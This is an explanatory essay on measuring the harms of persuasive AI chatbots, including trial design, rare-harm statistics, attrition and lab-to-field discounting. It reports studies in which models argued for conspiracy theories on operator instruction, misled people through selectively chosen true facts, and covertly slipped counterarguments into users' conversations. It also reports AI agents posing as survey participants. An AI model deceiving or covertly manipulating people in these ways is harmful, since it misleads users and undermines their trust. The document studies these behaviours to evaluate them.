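Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model did not argue for it and often argued against it. When it did comply, it had 64% of the standard model's effect, because it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and omitting context. A fact-checker reviewing those conversations claim by claim would find little to object to. The safeguard also depends on the developer, since an operator who wants to mislead people will not add the instruction.

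When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued for it in only 21% of conversations and against it in 63%. Belief in those theories fell by 14 points on average. The other three frontier models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so developers can evidently build stronger safeguards than most of them had. But GPT-5.2's result is not a worst case, because Costello and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, while a determined operator would keep rewording them.

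The damage was also smaller in some respects than the changes in belief suggest. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion increased it by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases could be clearly distinguished from chance.

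A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, brought belief below its starting level. However, this correction came immediately after the first conversation, and a real propagandist would not arrange one. All participants also began with a belief between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale, so people with firm views might change their beliefs less.

People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while age and politics made no reliable difference. This supports adjusting laboratory results for trust before adjusting for demographic traits. An operator could also use this finding to target people who trust AI more.

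Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model will argue for a conspiracy theory, but they need participants to find out whether anyone would believe it. Even evaluators who start with hostile users will therefore end up running controlled experiments, though they would test the most dangerous instructions they had found instead of the ones an ordinary operator would use.

### How many conversations it takes to see a rare harm

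If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If evaluators see no harm in n conversations, the approximate 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations therefore takes about 30,000 conversations to find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before trusting a report of none.

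A test that finds no harm in 1,000 conversations is still compatible with a harm rate of 3 in 1,000. An assistant that has 100 million conversations a week could pass that test and produce up to 300,000 harmful ones in that time.

Even 30,000 conversations can be far too few. If the evaluators recognise only half of the harmful cases, they need 60,000. Repeated conversations with the same person also provide less information than conversations with different people. The harm may affect only certain users, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups as well. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so a random sample of 30,000 would include only about 100. If none of those 100 led to harm, the rate of harm among vulnerable users could still be as high as 3%.

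Seeing a harm once doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, either. Suppose one person in 10,000 would have a mental health crisis without the chatbot, and two in 10,000 would with it. A randomised trial would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Targeted testing finds rare harms sooner because the testers choose the conversations. They might play users in distress, or campaign staff who want false stories about an opponent. If one such conversation in 20 goes wrong, about 60 conversations, instead of 30,000, give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

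But the testers still wouldn't know how common the harm is after release. If 1 in 500 real conversations resembles theirs, the rate of harm is 1 in 10,000. If only 1 in 50,000 does, the rate is 1 in a million. A developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth the annoyance to ordinary users would want to know which rate applies. The testers can't use the rule of three when they find nothing, because it assumes a random sample. Usage logs could later provide an estimate, although it would go out of date as hostile users changed their approach.

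Jones, Tong and colleagues use a small random sample of queries to forecast the risk from a much larger number. They estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model never gives one, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. However, the method assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and the simulated adversaries in the misuse tests did not adapt. The researchers also examined what models write, such as dangerous technical information, and not whether it persuades anyone.

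### Dishonest participants

Participants in an evaluation can themselves be adversaries. Panel members may have an AI answer for them or run software that completes the whole study. They can also adapt to the researchers' checks, just as hostile users adapt to a model's safeguards.

AI assistance seems to be rare on Prolific, the platform that Hackenburg and colleagues used. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their 712,930 Prolific submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of them, and the rate did not detectably increase over more than three years. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved and paid for almost all of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies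 whose instructions prohibited AI. The true rate on Prolific could be higher than 1%, because most of these workers also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues couldn't observe, or lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week may rely on AI more than the average worker.

Estimates of fully automated participation vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It reports agents in 11% to 16% of the Mechanical Turk samples and in at most 1% on every other platform. Careless or dishonest humans were a bigger problem. Prolific funded the study and built the agent detector it used. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because they have no access to the detector.

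*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of in-person participants. Some of those who failed online may have been inattentive humans, so the share of AI agents could be lower than these figures.

Mechanical Turk's sample quality looks especially poor. In a short survey described in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers flagged 84% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using AI, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. The reassuring comparisons by Coppock and colleagues used Mechanical Turk samples from before chatbots were common, so they are weak evidence for the platform's quality today.

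Standard survey checks don't reliably catch AI agents. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built agents from three small open models, and these agents passed the attention checks in a test survey every time. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers distinguished agents from humans best.

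Bot-detection tools can also give different results for the same sample. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) checked about 1,800 American participants for bots. Prolific's tool found none, while reCAPTCHA, a common test for automated visitors, flagged 15.

The current low rates on better platforms may not last. Three of the agents that Rilla and colleagues tested ran on a single computer for the price of the electricity, and another cost $0.04 per survey. Human participants earned £0.75 for the same survey.

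In a persuasion trial, fake participants can bias the result in either direction. If 10% of participants are bots whose ratings never change, a true effect of 10 points will look like 9. If the bots agree with whatever the persuader argues, the effect will look larger than it is. Estimates of rare harms are much more vulnerable to this problem. In 30,000 conversations, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 will affect about three people, but if 1% of participants are bots, there will be about 300 fake participants. A few strange answers from them could hide the real cases or be mistaken for additional ones.

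Paying hostile users to take part invites another kind of fraud. Suppose 2% of a panel is truly hostile, and 2% of the others claim to be hostile to get the fee. About half of those who enrol will then be impostors, and they may be much easier to persuade than truly hostile users.

Costello and colleagues faced a similar risk, because they used a marketplace with many bots and duplicate respondents to recruit people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They made applicants describe a theory in their own words and give reasons for and against believing it, and used an AI classifier to check the descriptions. They screened applicants before random assignment, so the screening could not make the two groups differ.

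## Whether to count everyone offered the system or only those who use it

Screening people before random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but dropping people afterwards can bias it. Analysts of persuasion trials have a strong temptation to drop non-users because most people offered a chatbot never open it, so counting everyone may produce a tiny effect even if the chatbot works well on its users. But if they drop the non-users, they may report a large effect for a chatbot that does nothing.

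### Three ways to analyse the same trial

Suppose a developer offers the moon-landing chatbot to 1,000 people chosen at random from 2,000, and the rest have no access to it. Half of each group are open-minded, and their belief in the hoax averages 40 on the 100-point scale. The other half are stubborn and average 70. All the open-minded people who get the offer talk to the chatbot, and none of the stubborn people do. The chatbot's arguments don't change anyone's belief.

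| Analysis | Who is compared | Average belief | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | Everyone with the offer, and everyone without it | 55 and 55 | 0 points |
| Per-protocol | People who followed their assignment: 500 users with the offer, and 1,000 people without it | 40 and 55 | −15 points |
| As-treated | All 500 users, and all 1,500 non-users, whatever their assignment | 40 and 60 | −20 points |

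Only the intention-to-treat analysis gives the right answer. The per-protocol analysis leaves the stubborn people out of one group but not the other, and the as-treated analysis moves them into the comparison group. Both attribute to the chatbot a difference that existed before anyone opened it, and a larger sample would not correct this error. If the stubborn people had opened the chatbot instead, because they wanted an argument, a per-protocol analyst would have concluded that it strengthened belief in the hoax by 15 points.

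Thomas Permutt, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives his own view of the general rule in a set of slides, *The Per Protocol Principle* (2025). He says that comparisons of all randomised patients are valid, while other subsets may be confounded, meaning that they differ for reasons besides the treatment. He notes that epidemiologists compare such subsets all the time, but the work is hard and the results may be controversial. With the moon chatbot, an analyst could adjust for open-mindedness, but only if someone had measured it before making the offer.

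### The effect on people who take up the offer

Researchers can estimate the effect on users without dropping anyone from the analysis. They first group people by whether they would use the chatbot with and without an offer. Compliers would use it only if offered it, always-takers would use it either way, never-takers would not use it in either case, and defiers would use it only if not offered it.

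Suppose there are no defiers, and the offer affects people only by leading them to use the chatbot. Then it can't change anything for always-takers, who use the chatbot in both groups, or for never-takers, who use it in neither. The whole difference between the groups comes from compliers:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × complier effect

Nobody can identify the individual compliers, but researchers can work out how many there are. Users in the offered group are compliers and always-takers, while users in the other group are always-takers only. Subtracting one share from the other leaves the compliers, so

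complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (uptake with the offer − uptake without it)

Suppose 20% of the offered group use the chatbot, nobody else can get it, and the groups' outcomes differ by 1 point. The complier effect is then 1 / 0.2 = 5 points. It is also 5 points if uptake is 30% with the offer and 10% without it, because the difference in uptake is still 20 percentage points. For the useless chatbot, the formula correctly gives 0 / 0.5 = 0.

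The formula can go wrong in several ways:

- The offer may itself change beliefs. If an invitation that mentions evidence for the landings moves non-users by 0.25 points, the intention-to-treat effect rises from 1 point to 1.2, and the formula gives 6 points instead of 5.
- Some people may be defiers. A user who would have found the chatbot on his own might avoid it because a notification annoyed him.
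- Effects may spill over. If a user forwards the chatbot's best argument to his sister in the other group, her belief falls too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

Dividing by uptake also magnifies chance error. If the 95% interval for the 1-point difference runs from 0.2 to 1.8, the interval for the complier effect runs from 1 to 9.

Even a precise estimate of the complier effect applies only to people who use the chatbot because someone offered it to them. A developer can't infer from it how always-takers respond, or how never-takers would respond if they had to use the chatbot. A paid experiment with forced exposure measures the effect on a different group, so its result may differ from the complier effect even when both studies are sound.

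### How many people answer an AI campaign text

The US campaigns that used chatbots to text voters in 2026 provide some real uptake figures. A human usually writes the first message and the AI takes over when the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. The first text is therefore the offer, and a reply roughly counts as uptake.

Before a state Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million Wisconsin voters it had identified as undecided. The group told reporters that over 10,000 responded, according to *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot* (2026), a report by Wisconsin Public Radio. That is an uptake of about 0.9%. According to TelcoNews, the companies behind another service, IONCandidate, reported a 2% response to nearly 71,000 texts and a peak rate of 4.77%. They described the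 peak as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a standard of about 1%.

Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, gave NPR higher figures. It said 5% to 10% of people responded, and 10% to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. That means between 0.5% and 2% of the people it texted had a conversation of that length. But the firm counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per 100 texts. The response rate and the conversation count could both be right if the firm texted each voter several times.

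All these figures come from organisations that benefit from looking successful, and a reply can be an insult or a request to stop. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns mainly want to record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. Uptake of persuasive conversations may therefore be lower still.

At 1% uptake, the complier formula multiplies the difference between groups by 100, along with any error in it. The Wisconsin text invited questions about Taylor's "record and why it matters", so the invitation was itself a small piece of campaigning. Texts can affect behaviour without any AI. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* reports that in Rhode Island at least 10% of texted voters updated their registration, against 9% of the others. If the texts caused that difference, a trial comparing AI texting with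 no texting could find a 1-point effect even if the AI persuaded nobody. Dividing by 1% would then give a complier effect of 100 points, wrongly implying that the AI changed the behaviour of everyone who used it.

A better trial would send everyone the same first text and randomly assign only the people who reply, as in the Reddit experiment on toxic comments. Some would get the AI and others a plain acknowledgement. The researchers would not have to follow a million people who never answered, but they would still have to report how many replied.

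### How dilution hides harm

An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone offered the chatbot, so people who ignored it bring the estimated effect closer to zero. This makes the analysis cautious when a health agency claims that its chatbot reduces fear of vaccines, because a benefit that is visible despite the non-users is probably larger among users. The same dilution favours a developer who claims that a chatbot does no harm, because it makes any harm to users look smaller.

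If 5% of people offered an investment chatbot use it, and it causes 2% of those users to lose their savings, the harm across everyone offered the chatbot is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If 1% of people would have lost their savings anyway, a trial with 20,000 people in each group would have, on average, about 220 losses with the offer and 200 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But if the developer then offered the chatbot to a billion people, it would cause a million of them to lose their savings.

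The intention-to-treat effect gives the right total here, since 0.1% of a billion is a million. It would be a mistake to dismiss 0.1 percentage points as negligible. It would also be a mistake to treat a non-significant result as zero, since the upper end of the interval is compatible with three million victims.

If uptake later rose from 5% to 50%, the same rate of harm among users would give ten million victims instead of one million.

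### The parallel with non-inferiority trials

Medical statisticians know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a treatment is worse than an alternative by more than an acceptable margin. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), researchers who want to show that a new drug is better need a 95% interval for its advantage that lies entirely above zero, but to show that it is not unacceptably worse, they need only an interval that lies entirely above minus the margin. The draft applies the same reasoning to safety, where researchers try to rule out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment.

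Careless measurement and patients who skip their pills make it harder to show a benefit in an ordinary trial, but in a non-inferiority trial they can make a bad drug look acceptable by making the two groups look more alike. The draft calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". If assay sensitivity is in doubt, a finding of non-inferiority may be impossible to interpret.

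Suppose a regulator will accept a chatbot that gives a dangerous health belief to at most 0.5% of its users, and the chatbot gives it to 4%. In an experiment where everyone has the conversation, the interval might run from 3 to 5 percentage points, and the chatbot fails. In a field trial with 5% uptake, the average effect across everyone offered the chatbot is 0.2 points, and the interval might run from 0 to 0.4. The chatbot now passes, even though its effect on users is the same, because the regulator applied a margin meant for users to an effect that includes non-users. Dividing by uptake gives a complier effect of 4 points with an interval from 0 to 8, and the chatbot fails again.

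A margin is unclear until someone specifies whom it covers. If the regulator meant the 0.5% margin to apply to everyone offered the chatbot, the pass is legitimate, but the regulator should say that it has decided to tolerate up to five million new believers for every billion people offered it.

The European Medicines Agency's draft recommends checking assay sensitivity directly, where ethics permit, by adding a placebo group and seeing whether the established drug beats placebo. Evaluators of persuasive AI could similarly give a third group a chatbot known to change minds on a harmless subject. If the trial can't distinguish the effect of that chatbot from that of no chatbot, its failure to find harm from the new one isn't reassuring.

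Medical researchers often report a per-protocol analysis alongside the intention-to-treat analysis in these trials, hoping to undo the dilution. This works poorly for chatbots, because a per-protocol analysis of completed conversations would exclude someone who became distressed and left after three messages, and evaluators are looking for people like her.

### The case for counting everyone anyway

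Permutt observes that non-compliance occurs in real life as well as in trials, and that doctors and regulators should take it into account. The argument applies well to AI, since a regulator cannot make anyone use a chatbot. The intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone offered the system, includes people who left upset after three messages and people who were misled by the invitation alone. It stays valid even if there are defiers, people who would use the system only if they were not offered it.

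Defenders of intention-to-treat can also say that the problem in the investment example is how people read the results, not the analysis. If the developer had published the interval and multiplied it by the number of people who would be offered the chatbot, nobody would have called it safe.

This reply is convincing when the choice is between releasing a product and withholding it, provided that uptake stays close to its level in the trial. It is less useful for advising users. An average that includes teenagers who never open a companion chatbot doesn't help a parent decide whether to let their child talk to one. Evaluators should put the intention-to-treat effect first when they claim a benefit. When they claim that a system is safe, they should also report the complier effect and uptake, so that others can recalculate the total harm if more people start using it.

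### Users who quit, switch or argue back

Drug regulators now ask researchers to settle such questions before a trial begins. ICH, an international body through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, adopted a framework for this in 2019. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) requires an estimand to specify the population, the comparison, the outcome, the summary used to compare groups, such as a difference in averages, and how to handle intercurrent events. These are events that occur after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists.

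The framework describes five strategies for handling these events. For a user who quits the moon chatbot after two messages, each strategy corresponds to a different research question.

| Strategy | Question about the moon chatbot |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How does the offer change average belief after a month, whether or not people quit? |
| Hypothetical | How would it change belief if nobody quit? |
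| Composite | How does it change the share of people who finish the conversation and end up doubting the hoax, with quitting counted as failure? |
| While on treatment | How does belief change up to the moment when people quit? |
| Principal stratum | How does belief change among people who would finish the conversation if they got the offer? |

The treatment-policy strategy leads to the intention-to-treat effect. The complier effect belongs to the principal-stratum strategy, since compliers are defined by what they would do if assigned to each group. The European Medicines Agency's addendum warns against confusing such a stratum with the people who actually quit in each group. If one group argues with a chatbot about the moon and the other chats with it about pets, people who quit the argument may be angry, while people who quit the chat may just be bored. Comparing them would mix the chatbot's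 effect with the difference between angry and bored people.

Hypothetical questions need particular care. According to the addendum, it may be important to know how patients would have fared if no rescue medication had been available. It is much less clear that it matters how patients who stopped because of a side effect would have fared if they had continued. By the same reasoning, a regulator would have little use for an estimate of what users who quit in distress would believe if they had stayed.

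A user who switches to another chatbot resembles a patient who takes an additional drug. Suppose he leaves the moon chatbot and asks a general assistant, which also explains the evidence for the landings. Under the treatment-policy strategy, researchers still count his final belief, because people will also switch chatbots after release. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what he would have believed without the second assistant, which is closer to what the developer wants to know. If many people in both groups consult the same assistant, the groups will end up with similar beliefs for reasons unrelated to the moon chatbot. The addendum raises this concern about additional medication in non-inferiority trials.

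A user's arguing back usually needn't count as an intercurrent event, because the addendum allows researchers to define a treatment broadly enough to include expected changes, such as a background drug "dosed as required". The treatment here could be a conversation with the moon chatbot, including whatever the user says to it. A user who coaxes the chatbot into arguing for the hoax is a harder case, because he no longer receives anything the developer intended. A safety evaluator might use a composite outcome and count every such conversation as a failure, even if the user's belief stays the same.

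Quitting the chatbot is different from leaving the study. Someone who closes the chat but answers a survey a month later still provides the data needed for an intention-to-treat analysis, while someone who ignores the survey leaves data missing. The addendum advises researchers to record why data are missing, since a patient listed as lost to follow-up may have stopped because the treatment wasn't working. It encourages efforts to keep people in the study, but warns that preventing events that would happen in normal practice can make a trial less realistic. It is therefore sensible to pay people to answer the final survey, but paying them to keep talking to the chatbot changes the treatment.

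### People who leave the study

Missing data bias the comparison most when more people leave one group than the other, which is called differential attrition. If a debunking chatbot drives away the most committed believers, the people who remain will look less conspiratorial than the control group even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in two experiments, reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They began the first within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered Americans who had described a conspiratorial view of the event, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants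 to a Google Gemini model that tried to change their minds. A quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions, and a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event.

Little was known about either event, so the researchers put what the news organisations had reported into the model's instructions. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the debate about pets. Compared with the list of facts, the reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points.

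More people quit the debunking conversation than either alternative. The main analysis counted the dropouts' starting beliefs as their final beliefs, which assumes that the chatbot had no effect on them. That assumption is reasonably cautious when testing whether a chatbot helps, but it would be a bad default in a test for harm, because people might have quit after the chatbot made things worse.

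The researchers therefore also calculated Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee. In the Trump experiment, 97.7% of believers in the pets group finished, but only 89.8% in the debunking group. So some people who finished the pets debate would have quit if chance had put them in the debunking group. Their share of the finishers is

1 − 0.898 / 0.977 = 8.1%

This amounts to about ten people, and nobody knows which ten, so the method uses the two extremes. Removing the ten strongest believers from the pets group lowers its average and gives the smallest effect the chatbot could have had, while removing the ten weakest gives the largest. The true effect on people who would finish under either assignment lies between these bounds, apart from chance error.

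| | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who quit: debunking / pets / facts | 32 / 3 / 0 | 28 / 12 / 3 |
| Believers who finished: debunking / pets / facts | 89.8% / 97.7% / 100% | 97.2% / 96.5% / 99.6% |
| Difference from pets group, in points | −9.1 | −8.0 |
| Lee bounds | −12.0 to −7.5 | −8.2 to −7.4 |
| Bounds with chance error | −16.6 to −2.8 | −11.7 to −3.8 |
| Difference from facts group, in points | −4.6 | −6.2 |
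| Lee bounds | −9.0 to −1.8 | −7.6 to −5.6 |
| Bounds with chance error | −13.9 to 3.5 | −10.9 to −2.3 |

These differences don't exactly match the main results because they use simple averages that don't adjust for starting belief. In the Kirk experiment, the benefit holds in both comparisons. In the Trump experiment, it holds in the comparison with pets, but dropouts and chance together could explain the advantage over the list of facts.

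Lee bounds require that assignment affects quitting in only one direction. If the debunking chatbot drives some people away, it must not keep anyone who would have quit the debate about pets. The Kirk experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since a slightly larger share of believers quit the pets debate than the debunking conversation. Some people may quit from annoyance and others from boredom. The trimming would then correct for only the net difference of 0.7%, although 3% to 4% of each group was missing. This probably matters little here because so few people were missing, but it could matter a great deal in a product that most people abandon.

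The bounds leave out anyone who would quit, which is the larger limitation for a safety evaluator. About 24 of the 235 believers in the Trump experiment's debunking group quit. If each of them had become 20 points more convinced of the conspiracy, the chatbot would still have reduced belief by about 5 points on average, despite strengthening it in one person in ten.

Costello and colleagues also kept 34 conversations about Kirk in which the model wrongly claimed he had not been murdered. A per-protocol analysis might have dropped them as faulty treatment. Keeping them preserved the random assignment, and a chatbot deployed during breaking news would make such mistakes too. Excluding them barely changed the estimates of the immediate effects.

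The researchers invited participants back one to two months later, after another violent event, a shooting at a church in Michigan. In the Kirk experiment, 85.7% of believers in the debunking group returned, against 81.6% of those in the other two groups combined, and such selective return can alter a result. Assignment to the debunking conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about the Michigan shooting, but belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower (95% interval 0.1 to 6.6).

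When the researchers corrected that second result for who returned, by giving more weight to returners who resembled the people who stayed away, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and the interval included zero. In the Trump experiment, about 58% of believers returned in the debunking group, as did about 58% in the other groups combined. With or without the weighting, the odds that a debunked participant thought only a powerful few would learn the truth about a second assassination attempt were about half those of the others.

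A separate analysis of the Kirk experiment looked at how much each person's belief changed during the first session. About 12% of that change was still visible in beliefs about the church shooting, and 19% in beliefs about other conspiracy theories. This resembles an as-treated analysis, because it sorts people by something that happened after assignment. An open-minded person might both change her mind during the conversation and be slower to believe the next rumour. Costello and colleagues adjusted for starting beliefs and think such confounding is unlikely, but they treat the result as only suggestive.

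## How far lab effects shrink in ordinary use

Even after deciding whom to count, evaluators often have no field trial to draw on. They wouldn't need one if there were a fixed ratio between effects in ordinary use and effects in the laboratory. If effects in ordinary use were always a tenth as large, a chatbot that moved paid participants by 10 points would move the public by 1.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect disappears in ordinary use, and about whether the loss is similar enough across models, topics and products to apply a standard correction to lab results. Tadepalli thinks that very little of the effect carries over, and he treats the gap as a warning about tests of other hard-to-grade AI skills. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that lab results can greatly exaggerate the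 danger, but they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form attachments to them. If so, a correction based on first conversations would be too large for a chatbot that someone has used for a year.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The 2025 framework builds on the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Survey experiments measure only the second step, because they require participants to see the message.

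Chen and colleagues measured the second step in two experiments on Prolific, with 10,417 participants in total. In the first, people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. Claude introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human teacher called Nicole, which made no detectable difference. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The table gives the increase, relative to the unrelated video, in the share of people who agreed with the position.

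| Position | Chatbot (percentage points) | Human video (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| In-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, first experiment | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| The same participants five weeks later | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| In-state college tuition, second experiment | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Restroom access for transgender people | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across all three issues in the second experiment, the chatbot and the advertisements were about equally persuasive on this measure, but the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

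The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how the tuition video would do outside a survey. The experts imagined it as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip and guessed what share of a 16-point effect would remain one day after viewing. The median guess was 14%, or about 2.2 points, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

The experts' estimates differed by a factor of 60, which makes them a poor basis for a standard discount. The question was also fairly easy, because an unskippable advertisement always plays to the end. The experts only had to allow for inattention, a different audience and a day of forgetting. For a chatbot, they would also have had to guess how many people would start a conversation.

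Chen and colleagues tested that step directly with advertisements on Meta's platforms. The first campaign invited people to talk to a chatbot, and the second offered them $1 to do so.

| | Unpaid | Paid $1 |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Conversations with at least one statement from the user | 55 | 102 |
| Conversations with at least two | not given | 73 |
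| Spending on advertisements and gift cards | $199.74 | $264.35 |

Even with payment, only 0.9% of the people who saw the advertisement made two or more statements. That is close to the share of Wisconsin voters who answered an AI campaign text in 2026. In 59% of the paid conversations, the user wrote nothing, so the chatbot sent only its greeting.

These rates could rise as campaigns learn to use AI texts. But *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* describes penalties in public opinion both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it. These penalties could make voters less willing to reply.

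### What it costs to persuade someone

The two steps together determine the cost of gaining one supporter. Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation still has an effect of 5 percentage points five weeks later, so a campaign would have to pay for 20 conversations to gain one supporter. An unpaid conversation through Meta cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model, or about $74 per supporter. The cost per supporter was $53 with the $1 payment and $48 on Prolific.

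The paper assumes that only 1% of the video's 5-point effect would survive outside a survey. At 5 cents per view, a campaign would then have to spend $100 to show the video 2,000 times and gain one supporter. The paper calls these figures costs per vote, although the experiments measured agreement with a policy.

This estimate, which Simon cites, discounts the video by 99% but doesn't discount the chatbot. On that basis, chatbots seem to be the cheaper way to persuade people. The next table recalculates both prices for different discounts.

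| Share of the survey effect that survives | Price with the video | Price with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison uses the video's price from the top row and the chatbot's price from the bottom row. At the experts' median guess for how much of its effect the video keeps, its price falls from $100 to $7, and chatbots are far more expensive even if they lose none of their effect outside the survey. Chatbots are cheaper only if the video keeps less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of its effect, depending on how the campaign recruits people to talk to them.

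A conversation cost 48 to 74 times as much as a view of the video and was about equally persuasive. To be as cost-effective in ordinary use, it would have to keep 48 to 74 times as large a share of its effect as the video does. The chatbot's effect should probably be discounted less than the video's, since the campaign has already paid to find people willing to talk. But assuming that it keeps its full effect is too generous. The researchers counted a conversation with a single statement from the user as equal to a conversation in the survey, where the median participant made four. They also found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific.

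The estimate also depends on the price of a view. In Google's own data, unskippable advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, while Chen and colleagues used the $50 that practitioners reported from the 2024 election. At $8.10, the video would cost about $16 per supporter, even after discounting its effect by 99%. Timing is a smaller problem. The experts judged how much would remain after one day, but the calculation applies their lowest guess to an effect that had already faded for five weeks.

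Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently, and they call the calculation a bounding exercise. It works reasonably well as one, because even with nearly every assumption in its favour, the chatbot came out only somewhat cheaper than advertising. Under those assumptions, advertising the chatbot to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 supporters, or one in 2,300 people reached. But $48 to $74 is much too low as a forecast of what a campaign would pay for chatbot persuasion.

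Newer chatbots compare better with advertisements. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage, though the minimum wage figure relies on an adjusted estimate from an older study. Even a chatbot with twice the lab effect of a video would have to keep a share of that effect in ordinary use 24 to 37 times as large as the video's to match the video's price.

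### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Expert guesses are a weak substitute for observing people over time. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment that did observe them. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
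- A second group used the same kind of chatbot without the covert arguments.
- A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

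The ratio of the covert effect to the open one combines the loss from moving into ordinary use with the difference between covert and open persuasion, so it shouldn't be used as a discount on lab results. One chatbot slipped arguments into conversations that users had started for their own reasons, while the other set out to change people's minds and kept to the subject. If Kalla had paid people to sit through covert arguments in a laboratory, the effect might have been small there as well. A lesser problem is that the ratio depends on the unit, even within a single experiment. The covert effect is 9% of the open one in standard deviations and 5% in percentage points.

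The average could also be small because the arguments were weak or because users rarely encountered them. Suppose that an argument loses a fifth of its effect each week, roughly the rate implied by Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, and that the effects of repeated arguments add up. The same result of 0.034 would then imply very different effects per argument, depending on how often the policy came up.

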